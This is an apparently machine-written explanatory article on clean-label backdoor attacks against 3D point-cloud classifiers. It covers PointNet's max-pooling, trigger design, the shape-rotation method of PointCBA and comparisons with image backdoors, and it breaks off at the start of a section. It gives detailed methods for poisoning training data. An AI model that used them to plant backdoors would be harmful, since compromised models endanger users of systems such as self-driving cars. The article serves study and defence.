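# Clean-label backdoor poisoning of point-cloud models

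## What is a clean-label backdoor in a point-cloud model?

A clean-label backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model by altering a few of its training samples. Every altered sample keeps its correct label. The trained model works normally unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wanted.

Backdoor attacks began with image classifiers. Three groups later extended them to 3D point clouds, the kind of data that laser scanners on self-driving cars produce, and each presented its attack as the first. The groups were Xiang, Miller and colleagues in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021), Li, Chen and colleagues in *PointBA* (2021), and Tian, Jiang and colleagues in *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds* (2021). According to the overview in *Information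 Blackhole* (2026), most later work still concerns classifiers, which give each object one label.

### Point clouds and PointNet

A point cloud is a set of points in 3D space. Each point has three coordinates, and a point from a LiDAR sensor (a laser scanner) can also include the intensity of the reflected light. Unlike the pixels in an image, the points have no fixed order. A neural network therefore has to give the same answer for all *n*! orders in which the *n* points of a chair can be listed.

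Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, dealt with this by using a symmetric function, one whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs. Their network applies the same small function to every point separately and turns its coordinates into a longer vector of numbers. Then comes max-pooling: for each position in the vector, the network keeps the largest value that any point reached. The single vector that remains describes the whole shape, and the last layers turn it into a score for each class. A survey, *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), puts the network in one line:

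$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\max_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

Here *X* is the point cloud, φ is the function applied to each point, and ρ stands for the last layers. A network's feature space is the space of internal vectors it uses to represent its inputs.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each coordinate, so it discards most of the information in the cloud. Suppose φ gave three numbers per point, and a cloud had three points with the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.2). The pooled vector is (0.9, 0.8, 0.4), and deleting the last point would not change it. Adding a point with the vector (0.1, 0.1, 0.95) would change the pooled vector to (0.9, 0.8, 0.95), so this one point would determine a third of the pooled vector. Its effect does not shrink as the number of points grows, as it would if the values were averaged.

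Qi and colleagues proved the general result that every cloud has a set of critical points, no larger than the length *K* of the pooled vector, that determines the output. Removing any other point leaves the output unchanged, and so does adding points that exceed none of the maxima. They used this to explain why PointNet tolerates noise and missing points. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) reported that the same networks are vulnerable when an adversary chooses the changes, and that attacks aimed at the critical points succeed. An adversary can choose points that exceed the maxima, which random noise seldom does. A small cluster of added points can therefore set several entries of the pooled vector on its own, and poisoning has to train the last layers to associate those entries with a particular class.

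Nearly every experiment also uses two other networks, PointNet++ and DGCNN. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies the PointNet step repeatedly to nested groups of neighbouring points, so it also captures local structure. DGCNN, from *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (2018), links each point to its neighbours and rebuilds those links after every layer.

Experiments usually use computer-designed shapes. ModelNet40 holds 12,311 CAD models of man-made objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing, and ModelNet10 is a ten-category subset. ShapeNetPart has 12,128 training and 2,874 test objects in 16 categories, taken from the large repository that Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues described in *ShapeNet* (2015). Experimenters sample points evenly from the surface of each shape, most often 1,024 of them, and scale the result to a standard size.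 These clouds are much more even and complete than a real LiDAR scan, which records only the surfaces facing the sensor and may contain very few points from a distant pedestrian.

### The backdoor and its two measures

A trigger is a pattern that activates the backdoor, such as a small ball of extra points beside the object or a slight rotation of the whole shape. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to predict when the trigger is present. The attacker alters some of the training samples, and the fraction altered is the poison rate. The victim then trains on the altered set as usual, unaware of the attack.

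Write *f* for the trained model, *t* for the target class, *y* for the true class of an input *X*, and *T*(*X*) for the same input with the trigger in it. Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy are then

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(X)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big], \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(X) = y\big].$$

The condition *y* ≠ *t*, which excludes test samples that already belong to the target class, comes from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), a study of image classifiers. The formula in Li and colleagues has no such condition and averages over all inputs, so if the target class made up a tenth of the test set, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10%. Xiang and colleagues count only test samples from one source class that the attacker picks in advance. Success rates from different papers therefore do not always measure the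 same thing.

An attacker wants a high attack success rate, and also high clean accuracy because the victim will check it. Xiang and colleagues added 15 poisoned samples, with false labels, to 8,843 clean ones from ModelNet40. An unpoisoned PointNet classified 88.5% of the test shapes correctly, and the poisoned ones averaged between 88.6% and 88.7%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned models' average attack success rate was 94% or more.

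The poison rate normally means the share of the whole training set that the attacker alters. Clean-label attackers mostly alter samples from the target class alone, so a low rate can still cover much of that class. In the main clean-label experiments of Li and colleagues, the attacker altered half of the target class, which was less than 5% of the training set.

### One car, poisoned both ways

Suppose an attacker adds a small ball of points next to a car-shaped training sample that is correctly labelled "car". The attack is clean-label if the attacker leaves the label as "car", and dirty-label if they change it to another class.

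| | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| Points | car with a ball beside it | car with a ball beside it |
| Label in the poisoned set | "table" | "car" |
| Target class | table | car |
| Intended effect after training | other objects with the ball come out as "table" | other objects with the ball come out as "car" |
| Comparing label with shape | shows a mismatch | shows no mismatch |

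The dirty-label version is also called poison-label or label flipping. Its attacker can take shapes from any class and relabel them as the target class, whereas a clean-label attacker usually has to start from shapes that already belong to the target class. *PointNCBW* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It alters shapes from other classes but keeps their labels, which teaches the model to reject the target class when the trigger is present. The ball in the table is a simplification. In the clean-label case, the model can already learn the label from the car's own shape, so published attacks generally alter that shape as well.

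Li and colleagues built a poison-label attack, PointPBA, and a clean-label attack, PointCBA. Both names recur throughout the literature.

### Two readings of "clean-label"

Authors use "clean-label" for two different conditions. The first is that nobody changed the labels of the poisoned samples. Tian and colleagues describe their poisoned samples as having altered content and unchanged labels, and the threat model for PointCBA rules out label changes. The second is that the labels look correct to a person. Turner and colleagues call an attack label-consistent if all the poisoned samples "appear *correctly labeled* to a human". Tian and colleagues also use this second sense when they require a poisoned sample to be visually consistent with its true label.

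A poisoned sample whose label is unchanged usually also looks correctly labelled, but either condition can hold without the other. Turner and colleagues show images under increasingly strong perturbations, and the most heavily perturbed ones look plainly wrong although their labels are untouched. An attacker could also change a label without giving a reviewer much to object to, for example by relabelling a small, ambiguous dresser as a night stand in ModelNet10, which has separate classes for the two.

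One common measure is the percentage of altered samples whose label disagrees with the true category. Wei and colleagues report 100% for all the poison-label attacks they test and 0% for the clean-label ones. A score of 0% means that the labels still match the original objects, but a person who looked at the altered clouds might still disagree with the labels. That judgement is harder to make for a scatter of 1,024 points than for a photograph, and Li and colleagues remark that sparse, irregular clouds may complicate human inspection.

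It is better to classify attacks by whether they change the recorded labels, because anyone can check this by reading the algorithm. Whether the poisoned shapes look right depends on the viewer and on how much the attacker changed them, and has to be judged separately for each attack.

### Are IRBA and iBA clean-label attacks?

Papers disagree about which attacks count as clean-label. In *MIRAGE*, which presents an attack on LiDAR object detectors, Parsons and Li (2026) list five earlier methods as clean-label work on point-cloud classifiers, including IRBA and iBA. But Wei and colleagues classify IRBA as a poison-label attack.

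Gao, Bai and colleagues introduced IRBA in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), where they headed their threat model "poison-label backdoor attack". The attack rotates and scales a shape around several anchor points and blends the results into one smooth deformation, which serves as the trigger. They draw the samples to be poisoned from classes other than the target, then deform each shape and change its label to the target label, so every poisoned sample is mislabelled.

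Bian, Tian and Liu (2024) also call their method, *iBA*, a poisoned-label attack, and they change the labels of the altered samples to the target, "bed" in their illustration. They pass each shape through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and use the small errors in the rebuilt shape as the trigger. The paper excludes the method of Tian and colleagues as a clean-label task outside its scope.

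So both are dirty-label attacks, and the list in *MIRAGE* is mistaken. The mistake probably arose because both triggers are nearly invisible deformations, and an invisible trigger is easily confused with a correct label. *PointNCBW* classes IRBA as poison-label, which may be further evidence, since Kuofeng Gao, the first-named author of the IRBA paper, is also an author of *PointNCBW*. However, *PointNCBW* calls PointCBA the only existing clean-label attack on point clouds, omitting the one that Tian and colleagues had published three years earlier.

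Gao and colleagues report success rates between 90.5% and 99.2% for IRBA, which is not a clean-label attack, across three datasets and four networks at a poison rate of 10%. Counting those figures as clean-label results would greatly overstate what an attacker can do with correct labels.

### Who could plant one

The most familiar attacker contributes data to a shared collection. Xiang and colleagues describe a training authority that gathers point clouds from the public, including one malicious donor. This donor knows nothing about the victim's network or training settings and never sees the other donors' data. The donor needs a way to get samples accepted and enough data of the same kind to train a surrogate model (a stand-in for the victim's network, used to work out the trigger). Tian and colleagues give the example of detailed road maps learned from the scans of many anonymous vehicles.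 The attacker described by Bian and colleagues has more freedom and publishes a whole contaminated dataset online for others to download.

According to *3D ShapeNets* (2014), ModelNet's makers downloaded CAD models from 3D Warehouse and from a search engine that covered 261 CAD websites. They paid online workers to remove miscategorised models, a check that a poisoned model with a correct label would have passed. They then went through the models by hand and deleted irrelevant objects, such as a floor or a person standing beside the item. This second check could have removed a trigger such as a ball floating next to a car, even if the car was correctly labelled.

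In clean-label attacks, the attacker often knows more than Xiang's donor does. Before altering any shapes, PointCBA's algorithm trains a clean model with the same structure as the victim on the full training set. Turner and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most people use standard ones, and treat a less informed attacker as a separate case. The attacker uses the extra knowledge to calculate how to alter the shapes, a step that a dirty-label attacker can often skip.

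Parsons and Li consider a different kind of attacker, who never edits the dataset but places an object where data-collection vehicles will scan it, so that it appears on a small fraction of the recorded cars. This attacker has to leave the labels correct, because annotation happens later, inside a company or under review, and the attacker has no access to it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's detector, but does need public driving data and examples of the target class to train a surrogate. Parsons and Li insert the points digitally in their experiments and leave open whether the attack would work with a physical object.

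A dataset's owner can also plant the backdoor. Wei and colleagues use a clean-label backdoor as a watermark, so that the owner can query a suspicious model to find out whether somebody trained it on the dataset without permission.

### The clean-model control

If a model classifies 40% of chairs with a trigger as the target class, a backdoor may be responsible. But the added points may also make a chair resemble the target class to any network of that type, poisoned or not. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter uses a clean-model control, which is the same kind of model trained without poison and tested on the same triggered inputs. Only the difference between the two models' success rates is evidence of a backdoor.

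Added points can cause a model to misclassify a shape even if the model was never poisoned. Xiang and colleagues added 32 points to each of a set of test shapes, at positions calculated to make a surrogate model classify the shapes as the target class, and then tested the altered shapes on networks trained on clean data. For many pairs of classes, the points had almost no effect. But PointNet++ classified 45% of the altered vases as curtains, and DGCNN classified 40.5% of them that way. Xiang and colleagues noted that such attacks transfer poorly, since two networks may select different critical points from the same cloud, and on average they are right. For vases and curtains, though, a reported success rate of 45% would not have been evidence that poisoning had worked.

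Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model matters most when success rates are moderate and the attacker has optimised the trigger against an unpoisoned model. Clean-label attacks often meet one or both of these conditions. This control is easily confused with the unpoisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which most papers report. That accuracy helps show whether the poison damaged normal performance, but it can't show what the trigger does by itself, because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger.

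Wei and colleagues ran a control with a model trained on clean data, because a dataset owner needs to be sure before accusing a company. Their trigger is a ball of 50 points meant to lower the model's confidence in the target class. On ModelNet40, with PointNet, confidence fell by 0.87 in the model trained on the watermarked data and by 0.02 in the control. The 0.02 drop was small but statistically significant, with a p-value around 10⁻¹¹, so a test with no safety margin would have flagged the model trained on clean data. They therefore require a drop of more than 0.2 before making an accusation.

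Parsons and Li compare their optimised trigger, a ball of points, with a ball of randomly placed points. One detector trained on data containing the optimised ball and the other on data containing the random one, so the gap between the two detectors measures what the optimisation added. Measuring how either ball would affect an unpoisoned detector requires a separate test, on a detector trained on data without such balls.

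## Why does a trigger on correctly labelled shapes usually go unlearned?

A network trained on many ordinary cars can classify a correctly labelled car with a ball beside it from the car's shape, and using the ball as well would hardly improve the result. If the attacker instead puts the same ball beside a chair and labels the chair "car", the shape counts against the label and only the ball supports it. The network then has to connect the ball with "car", unless it memorises that particular chair.

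### How much a sample can teach

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of *p*, the probability of the labelled class. If *z<sub>y</sub>* is the logit of that class, then

$$L = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p - 1.$$

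Each training step raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that class. If the network gives a car a probability of 0.95 of being a car, the gradient on that logit has a size of 0.05. At a probability of 0.20, the size is 0.80, sixteen times as large, so the network learns mostly from hard samples.

The same factor determines how fast the network learns the trigger. In the last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of features. Let *h* be the strength of a feature that responds to the ball, *w* the weight from that feature to "car", and η the learning rate. One step on the poisoned car changes the weight by

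$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p)\,h.$$

With η = 0.01 and *h* = 1, raising *w* by 0.1 would take 200 steps at *p* = 0.95 and about 13 at *p* = 0.20, if *p* stayed fixed. In practice *p* rises during training, so the steps on an easy sample get even smaller.

At the start of training, every sample is hard because an untrained network with 40 classes gives each class a probability of around 1/40. The ball gains some weight at this stage. But ordinary car features occur in every car in the training set, while the ball occurs only in the poisoned ones, so the car features gain weight faster and *p*, the probability of the correct class, rises before the ball has gained much. The ball's weak association with "car" is little use to the attacker. If a chair's own shape puts the logit for "chair" 6 above the logit for "car", a ball that adds 1 to "car" still leaves "chair" ahead by 5.

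Turner and colleagues made the hard-sample argument for images in 2019, and Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the same reason for text, that the content of a target-class sample already fits its label. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) tested the argument directly on images. Its attacker ranks the target-class samples by the length of the error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer) and adds the trigger to the hardest ones, which have the longest vectors. This raised the success rate. The error vector is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so the ranking selects the samples with the largest training signal.

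### The baseline that failed

Turner and colleagues first tried the obvious attack, which was to add a standard trigger only to images of the target class and leave the labels unchanged. The trigger was a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner, and the images came from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Even when they poisoned 25% of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten possible target classes. With false labels, about 75 poisoned images were enough for a very successful attack.

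*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) later compared the two kinds of labelling with the trigger and the number of poisoned images held fixed. It tested two triggers, a small patch and a pattern blended faintly into the whole image. PubFig is a set of celebrity faces, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of objects.

| Dataset and poisoned images | Patch, labels kept | Patch, labels changed | Blended pattern, labels kept | Blended pattern, labels changed |
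|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25 images | 2.60% | 88.12% | 1.40% | 77.99% |
| PubFig, 3 images | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.55% | 30.17% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images | 0.23% | 0.39% | 0.52% | 0.47% |

On CIFAR-10, the difference in attack success comes almost entirely from the labels. But on Tiny-ImageNet false labels didn't help either, so a false label isn't enough when so few training examples are poisoned.

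An attacker can also make the model learn the trigger by poisoning far more of the target class. Zeng and colleagues found that the simple clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 needed to poison about 70% of that class. A victim could notice the attack, because the model gets worse at recognising target-class images without the trigger. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole target class, their model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified every clean image of that class.

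Attackers who want to poison fewer samples have three main options. They can push a sample's features away from its own class, pull them towards another class, or choose a trigger that already has features of the target class.

### Pushing a sample away from its own class

Turner and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger. Papers on point clouds call this kind of change feature disentanglement. Their first method uses a generative adversarial network, a model *G* that turns a short vector *z* into a realistic image. The attacker takes an image *x*₁ of the target class and an image *x*₂ of another class, and searches for the vectors *z*₁ and *z*₂ from which *G* best reproduces them. The attacker then generates an image part of the way between the two:

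$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\big).$$

At τ = 0 the result is close to the original, and at τ = 1 it is close to the image from the wrong class. (The paper prints the two weights the other way round, but its pictures and its chosen setting of τ = 0.2 fit this order.)

The other method is an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to mislead a model. Given a separate, pre-trained classifier with parameters θ, the attacker looks for the nearby image on which that classifier's loss is highest:

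$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \,\le\, \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta).$$

People normally use such perturbations to fool a trained model, but here the perturbations lower *p* during training, so the trigger receives a larger update. The attacker adds the trigger after perturbing the shape and keeps the original label.

Larger changes made both attacks more successful but made the labels less believable. Turner and colleagues chose τ = 0.2 and a total perturbation of 300, measured as a Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 5 levels per value. Every image they inspected at these settings still matched its label. With only 75 poisoned images, 1.5% of the target class, the adversarial version succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes, whereas the baseline was ineffective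 with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

They then made the trigger fainter and trained with data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the images. Augmentation nearly disabled a trigger in one corner, so they copied it into all four, and the attack worked again with at least 300 poisoned images. Wherever the faint trigger achieved more than 20% success, using the full-strength version at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Many later papers also make the trigger stronger at test time, which makes their success rates harder to compare.

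Two further experiments support the explanation. Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car images throughout training. With the trigger, the loss was no higher than on clean images. Without it, the loss on the same images stayed high, so the model was classifying them by the trigger and had not learned their visible content.

The other experiment shows that making the poisoned images hard to classify isn't enough. Adversarial perturbation worked better than interpolation, particularly when the changes were large, and Turner and colleagues suspected that the interpolated images were too blurry. A blurry image has few features of any class, so the model can fit it with only a weak link to the trigger, and that link then fails on a sharp test image. To test this, they added random noise to the poisoned images. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker.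 The best poisoned sample therefore has strong features of the wrong class, similar to what the trigger has to overcome at test time.

### Pulling a sample towards another class

Feature collision places a correctly labelled sample close to samples of another class in feature space. It began as an attack without a trigger, in which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, aimed to get one chosen test image *s* misclassified. They started from another image *b*, which belonged to the class they wanted the model to predict and was not in the victim's training set, and solved

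$$\min_x\; \|g(x)-g(s)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2,$$

where *g* gives the network's feature vector just before the logits. The first term brings the altered image close to *s* in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like *b*, with β setting the balance. The label of the altered image is still right to a human eye. But to fit that label, the classifier has to shift its decision boundary around a point that lies next to *s*, and *s* may end up on the wrong side as well.

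Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier of dogs and fish, in which the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image and one poisoned image. It succeeded every time and rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. They caution that this layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit any training set. When the victim retrained all the layers, the boundary barely moved. Retraining instead changed the early layers, which moved the poisoned image back to the rest of its class in feature space. In this setting, they needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the test image blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

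Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor by replacing *s* with *T*(*s*), an image from another class with the trigger pasted on:

$$\min_x\; \|g(x)-g(T(s))\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-b\|_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

The constraint limits the change in every pixel value, usually to 16 out of 255. The optimisation uses many images and trigger positions, so that the backdoor also works on new images. The trigger never appears in the training set.

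In two-class tests on ImageNet photographs, an unpoisoned classifier got 98.7% of the triggered images right. Poisoning with correctly labelled images cut that accuracy to 43.7%, and a conventional attack with the same number of mislabelled images cut it to 42.4%, so keeping the labels correct weakened the attack very little here. With twenty classes, the success rate was 69.3% when the attacker chose one source class, but 30.7% when the trigger had to work on images of any class, because a small set of poisoned images can't easily lie close to triggered images from nineteen different classes.

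The attack depends on features that the victim does not retrain much. Saha and colleagues found it weaker when the victim retrained three layers instead of one, and Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that it is ineffective against networks trained from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* uses gradient matching instead. The attacker computes the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to classify triggered images as the target class, then perturbs the correctly labelled samples until training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction. This reproduces the effect of a false label without bringing the samples' features close to another class.

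### A trigger that already resembles the target class

The attacks described so far start with an arbitrary trigger. Zeng and colleagues compute the trigger itself. Their method needs samples *D<sub>t</sub>* from the target class *t* and a surrogate model *f*<sub>sur</sub>, and it searches for one perturbation δ that makes all these samples look even more typical of their own class:

$$\delta^* = \underset{\delta \in \Delta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,t)\in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

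Here Δ is the set of allowed triggers, usually those that change no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. The attacker trains the surrogate on public images of other classes and then briefly on the target class, so the attack needs no data from the victim's other classes. When the attacker made the trigger three times stronger at test time, the attack reached 97.36% success on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images and 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet with 50.

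This is a problem for the hard-sample argument, because a trigger that raises *p* makes the poisoned samples easier, and by the formula above the model should learn less from them. But the model probably also has less to learn. It learns features like those in the trigger from ordinary target-class images anyway, so the poisoned samples only have to strengthen them. For the same reason, the clean-model control is essential for this kind of attack.

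### Image backdoors in 2025 and 2026

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is surprisingly effective even though it uses no surrogate and doesn't make the images harder to classify. It brightens and darkens alternate pixels by at most 10 levels out of 255. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 0.4% of the target class, it reached 95.72% success without strengthening the trigger at test time. A single poisoned image gave 74.41%. Unpoisoned models classified at most 5.20% of the images with this trigger as the target class, so the effect comes from the poisoning.

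The pattern comes from a search for a change that stands out against the natural variation between images. If Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, the search maximises δ<sup>⊤</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>δ over patterns δ of limited strength, which favours directions in which real images vary little. Adjacent pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and under a simple model of that similarity, the best pattern flips its sign at every pixel, with sign (−1)<sup>*u*+*v*</sup> at row *u* and column *v*. In the weight update, such a trigger has a large *h*, which compensates for a small 1 − *p*.

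A model can still learn an ordinary trigger from correctly labelled examples, but it learns slowly, at a rate that depends on the trigger. When Yang and colleagues compared attacks at 500 poisoned images, a fixed pattern of sinusoidal stripes reached 92.5%, although the corner pattern of Turner and colleagues had mostly failed with 1,250. The checkerboard has limits too. It needed 40% of the target class to reach 83.76% on 100 classes of larger ImageNet photographs, and it reached only 35.77% with 20 poisoned images on a small vision transformer trained from scratch.

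Published success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Yang and colleagues measured only 0.53% for the attack of Zeng and colleagues on CIFAR-10. They used 20 images instead of the original 25, limited the perturbation to 10 levels instead of 16, chose a different target class and, unlike the original experiment, did not strengthen the trigger at test time.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) uses real objects as triggers, including sunglasses on faces and objects such as tennis balls beside cats. A network can memorise a digital trigger because it is identical in every image, but the appearance of sunglasses changes with the light, distance and angle. Dao and colleagues therefore take the mislabelled photographs that a dirty-label attacker would have used and try to reproduce their effect on training by adding faint perturbations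 to correctly labelled images. One version matches the average features of the two sets, another matches their gradients, and a third matches the path that the model's parameters take during training. The victim in these experiments fine-tunes a pre-trained network. The attack did better than dirty-label baselines in hard physical settings.

An earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), includes the simple baseline, in which the attacker adds correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. The baseline's success rate was 0% for four of five pairs of people. For the fifth pair, it reached 81.5% with a tenth of the target class poisoned, but it was already 26.21% with no sunglasses photographs added, probably because the target person wore similar glasses in some ordinary photographs.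 Gradient matching succeeded 85% to 100% of the time for all five pairs at the larger of two perturbation limits, but no more than about 36% of the time on animals, where the trigger was a tennis ball, which hides much less of the cat than sunglasses hide of a face.

Clean-label attacks have spread beyond still photographs. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes one on video models that recognise actions. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) adapts the idea to training sets that mix real and generated images. It places the trigger in the internal representation of an image generator.

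### What changes for point clouds

The gradient argument applies to point clouds unchanged, since the classifiers use the same kind of loss. The image triggers are harder to transfer. The perturbation of Zeng and colleagues adds a fixed amount to the pixel at a given row and column, and the checkerboard alternates between neighbouring pixels, but a point cloud has no rows or columns. The seventeenth point may lie on a chair's leg in one file and on a car's roof in the next, so adding the same list of numbers to both would not produce the same pattern. An attacker has to define the trigger in space, for example as a ball at a certain position. The attacker also has to replace the limit on how much each pixel may change, for example with a limit on the distance between the original and altered clouds.

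An image has a fixed number of pixels, so a patch must replace some of them, whereas an attacker can add points beside the object in a point cloud and leave all the original ones in place. A trigger tends to go unlearned in this case because the object's full shape is still available to the network. However, the added points can still produce strong features, since max-pooling lets a few points set several entries of the pooled vector. The victim may also remove the added points before training by sampling fewer points from each cloud or filtering out stray ones.

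An attacker can make point-cloud samples harder to classify by rotating them, a method with no close equivalent in the image attacks above. PointNet works directly on coordinates, so turning a chair changes its input numbers, and a network trained only on upright shapes may then give the correct label a low probability. Turner and colleagues had to keep their perturbations small so that the labels stayed believable, but a rotated chair still plainly matches its label. Rotation helps the attacker less if the victim already trains on randomly rotated shapes. Li and colleagues designed PointCBA to use this sensitivity to rotation, and they also tested the trigger without rotation for comparison.

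## How does rotating target-class shapes make a model learn the trigger?

In PointCBA, the clean-label attack of Li and colleagues, the attacker rotates a correctly labelled table by up to 25°, which makes it harder for a network to recognise, and then replaces a few of its points with a small sphere beside it. The attacker wants the network to rely on the sphere to get the label right. At test time, the attacker adds the sphere to an unrotated chair, hoping the network will classify it as a table.

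### One formula for the rotation and the sphere

Li and colleagues write both changes as a single operation on a cloud *X*:

$$G(X) = (I - \mathrm{Diag}(\delta))\,XA + \mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\,B.$$

*X* is a matrix with *n* rows, one for each point, and three columns for the coordinates. The 3 × 3 matrix *A* rotates every point. *B* is the same size as *X* and holds points of the sphere. The vector δ consists of *n* zeros and ones, Diag(δ) is the square matrix with those values on its diagonal, and *I* is the identity matrix. The output keeps the rotated point from *X* where δ has a 0 and takes the point from *B* where δ has a 1.

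Each sphere point replaces an original point, so the cloud keeps the same number of points. At most 5% of the entries of δ are 1, which allows 51 replacements in a cloud of 1,024 points. The sphere in the experiments had about 30 points. The entries set to 1 are chosen at random, so the missing points come from all over the surface and the table stays nearly complete.

The formula only adds a sphere when *A* = *I*, and only rotates the shape when δ = 0. Li and colleagues use the sphere and the rotation as separate triggers in their dirty-label attacks, where a 10° rotation is enough to activate the backdoor. PointCBA uses the full formula, but only in training.

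They also derive a limit on how far the operation can move a cloud. If *r* is the largest distance between a rotated point and the sphere point that replaces it, then

$$\|G(X) - X\| \;\le\; \sigma(A^\top - I)\,\|X\| + r\,\|\delta\|_1.$$

The norm on the left adds up the distances all the points move, ‖δ‖₁ is the number of replaced points, and σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a rotation by an angle ω, that factor is 2 sin(ω/2). At 25° it is about 0.43, so a point can move by up to 43% of its distance from the centre of rotation. By this measure, the rotation usually changes the shape much more than the sphere does, because it moves almost every point.

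### Why a modest turn confuses the network

Rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, but point-cloud networks are sensitive to it. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested rotations on trained classifiers, using a search that learns which ranges of angles fool the network most often. Yue Zhao, the first author, later worked on PointCBA.

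The search had up to 100 tries per shape against a PointNet trained on ModelNet40. With turns of at most 22.5° about each of the three axes, it found a rotation that fooled the network for 98.2% of the shapes. The rate fell to 69.5% with turns of at most 11.25° and 18.0% with turns of at most 5.625°. The network's training had already included random turns about one axis. When Zhao and colleagues randomly rotated every training shape about all three axes, mean accuracy fell to 69.5%, which gives developers a reason not to use training to remove the weakness completely.

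These experiments show that some small rotation usually fools an already trained network. Poisoning differs because the victim trains on the rotated shapes and can learn from them.

### Choosing a rotation for each shape

The attacker begins by training a clean model and keeping the part of it, φ, that turns a cloud into a feature vector. The next step is to draw some target-class samples at random. For each drawn sample *X<sub>j</sub>*, the attacker looks for the rotation that takes its features furthest from those of the rest of the class, *P<sub>t</sub>*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Appendix of "PointBA"*, give the exact form:

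$$\max_{e,\,\omega} \sum_{X_i \in P_t \setminus \{X_j\}} \frac{\|\phi(X_j A_{e,\omega}) - \phi(X_i)\|}{\|\phi(X_j A_{e,\omega})\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\| = 1,\;\; 0 \le \omega \le \omega_{\max}.$$

Here *e* is the axis of rotation and ω is the angle. Writing a rotation this way lets the attacker limit its size with one number, ω<sub>max</sub>. A higher limit moves the features further but makes the rotation easier to notice. Li and colleagues set the limit at 25°.

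PointCBA's objective rewards distance from the table class without favouring any other class. It also divides by the length of the rotated shape's own feature vector, so a rotation can score well just by making the features weak. The search doesn't distinguish weak features from strong features of a wrong class. This may weaken the attack, because samples with weak features worked poorly as poison in the image experiments of Turner and colleagues.

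As the axis varies, the score has many local peaks, and a method that only climbs from its starting point may stop on a low one. Li and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for a global maximum with few trials. It fits a statistical model to the rotations tried so far, which gives every untried rotation a predicted score and an uncertainty. The next trial is the rotation *u* with the largest expected improvement,

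$$\mathrm{EI}_n(u) = \mathbb{E}_n\big[\max(g(u) - g_n^*,\, 0)\big],$$

where *g*(*u*) is the score of that rotation and *g*\*<sub>*n*</sub> is the best score after *n* trials. A rotation may come next because the model predicts a high score for it, or because little is known about that region. The method suits this problem, which has only three numbers to choose and needs a run of the network for every trial. The search starts with ten trial rotations spread over the range and then runs for at most 30 iterations per shape.

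Other methods can also work. Wei and colleagues, for example, optimise the rotations for their watermark by gradient descent, starting from the best of 30 random rotations.

### Adding the sphere after the rotation
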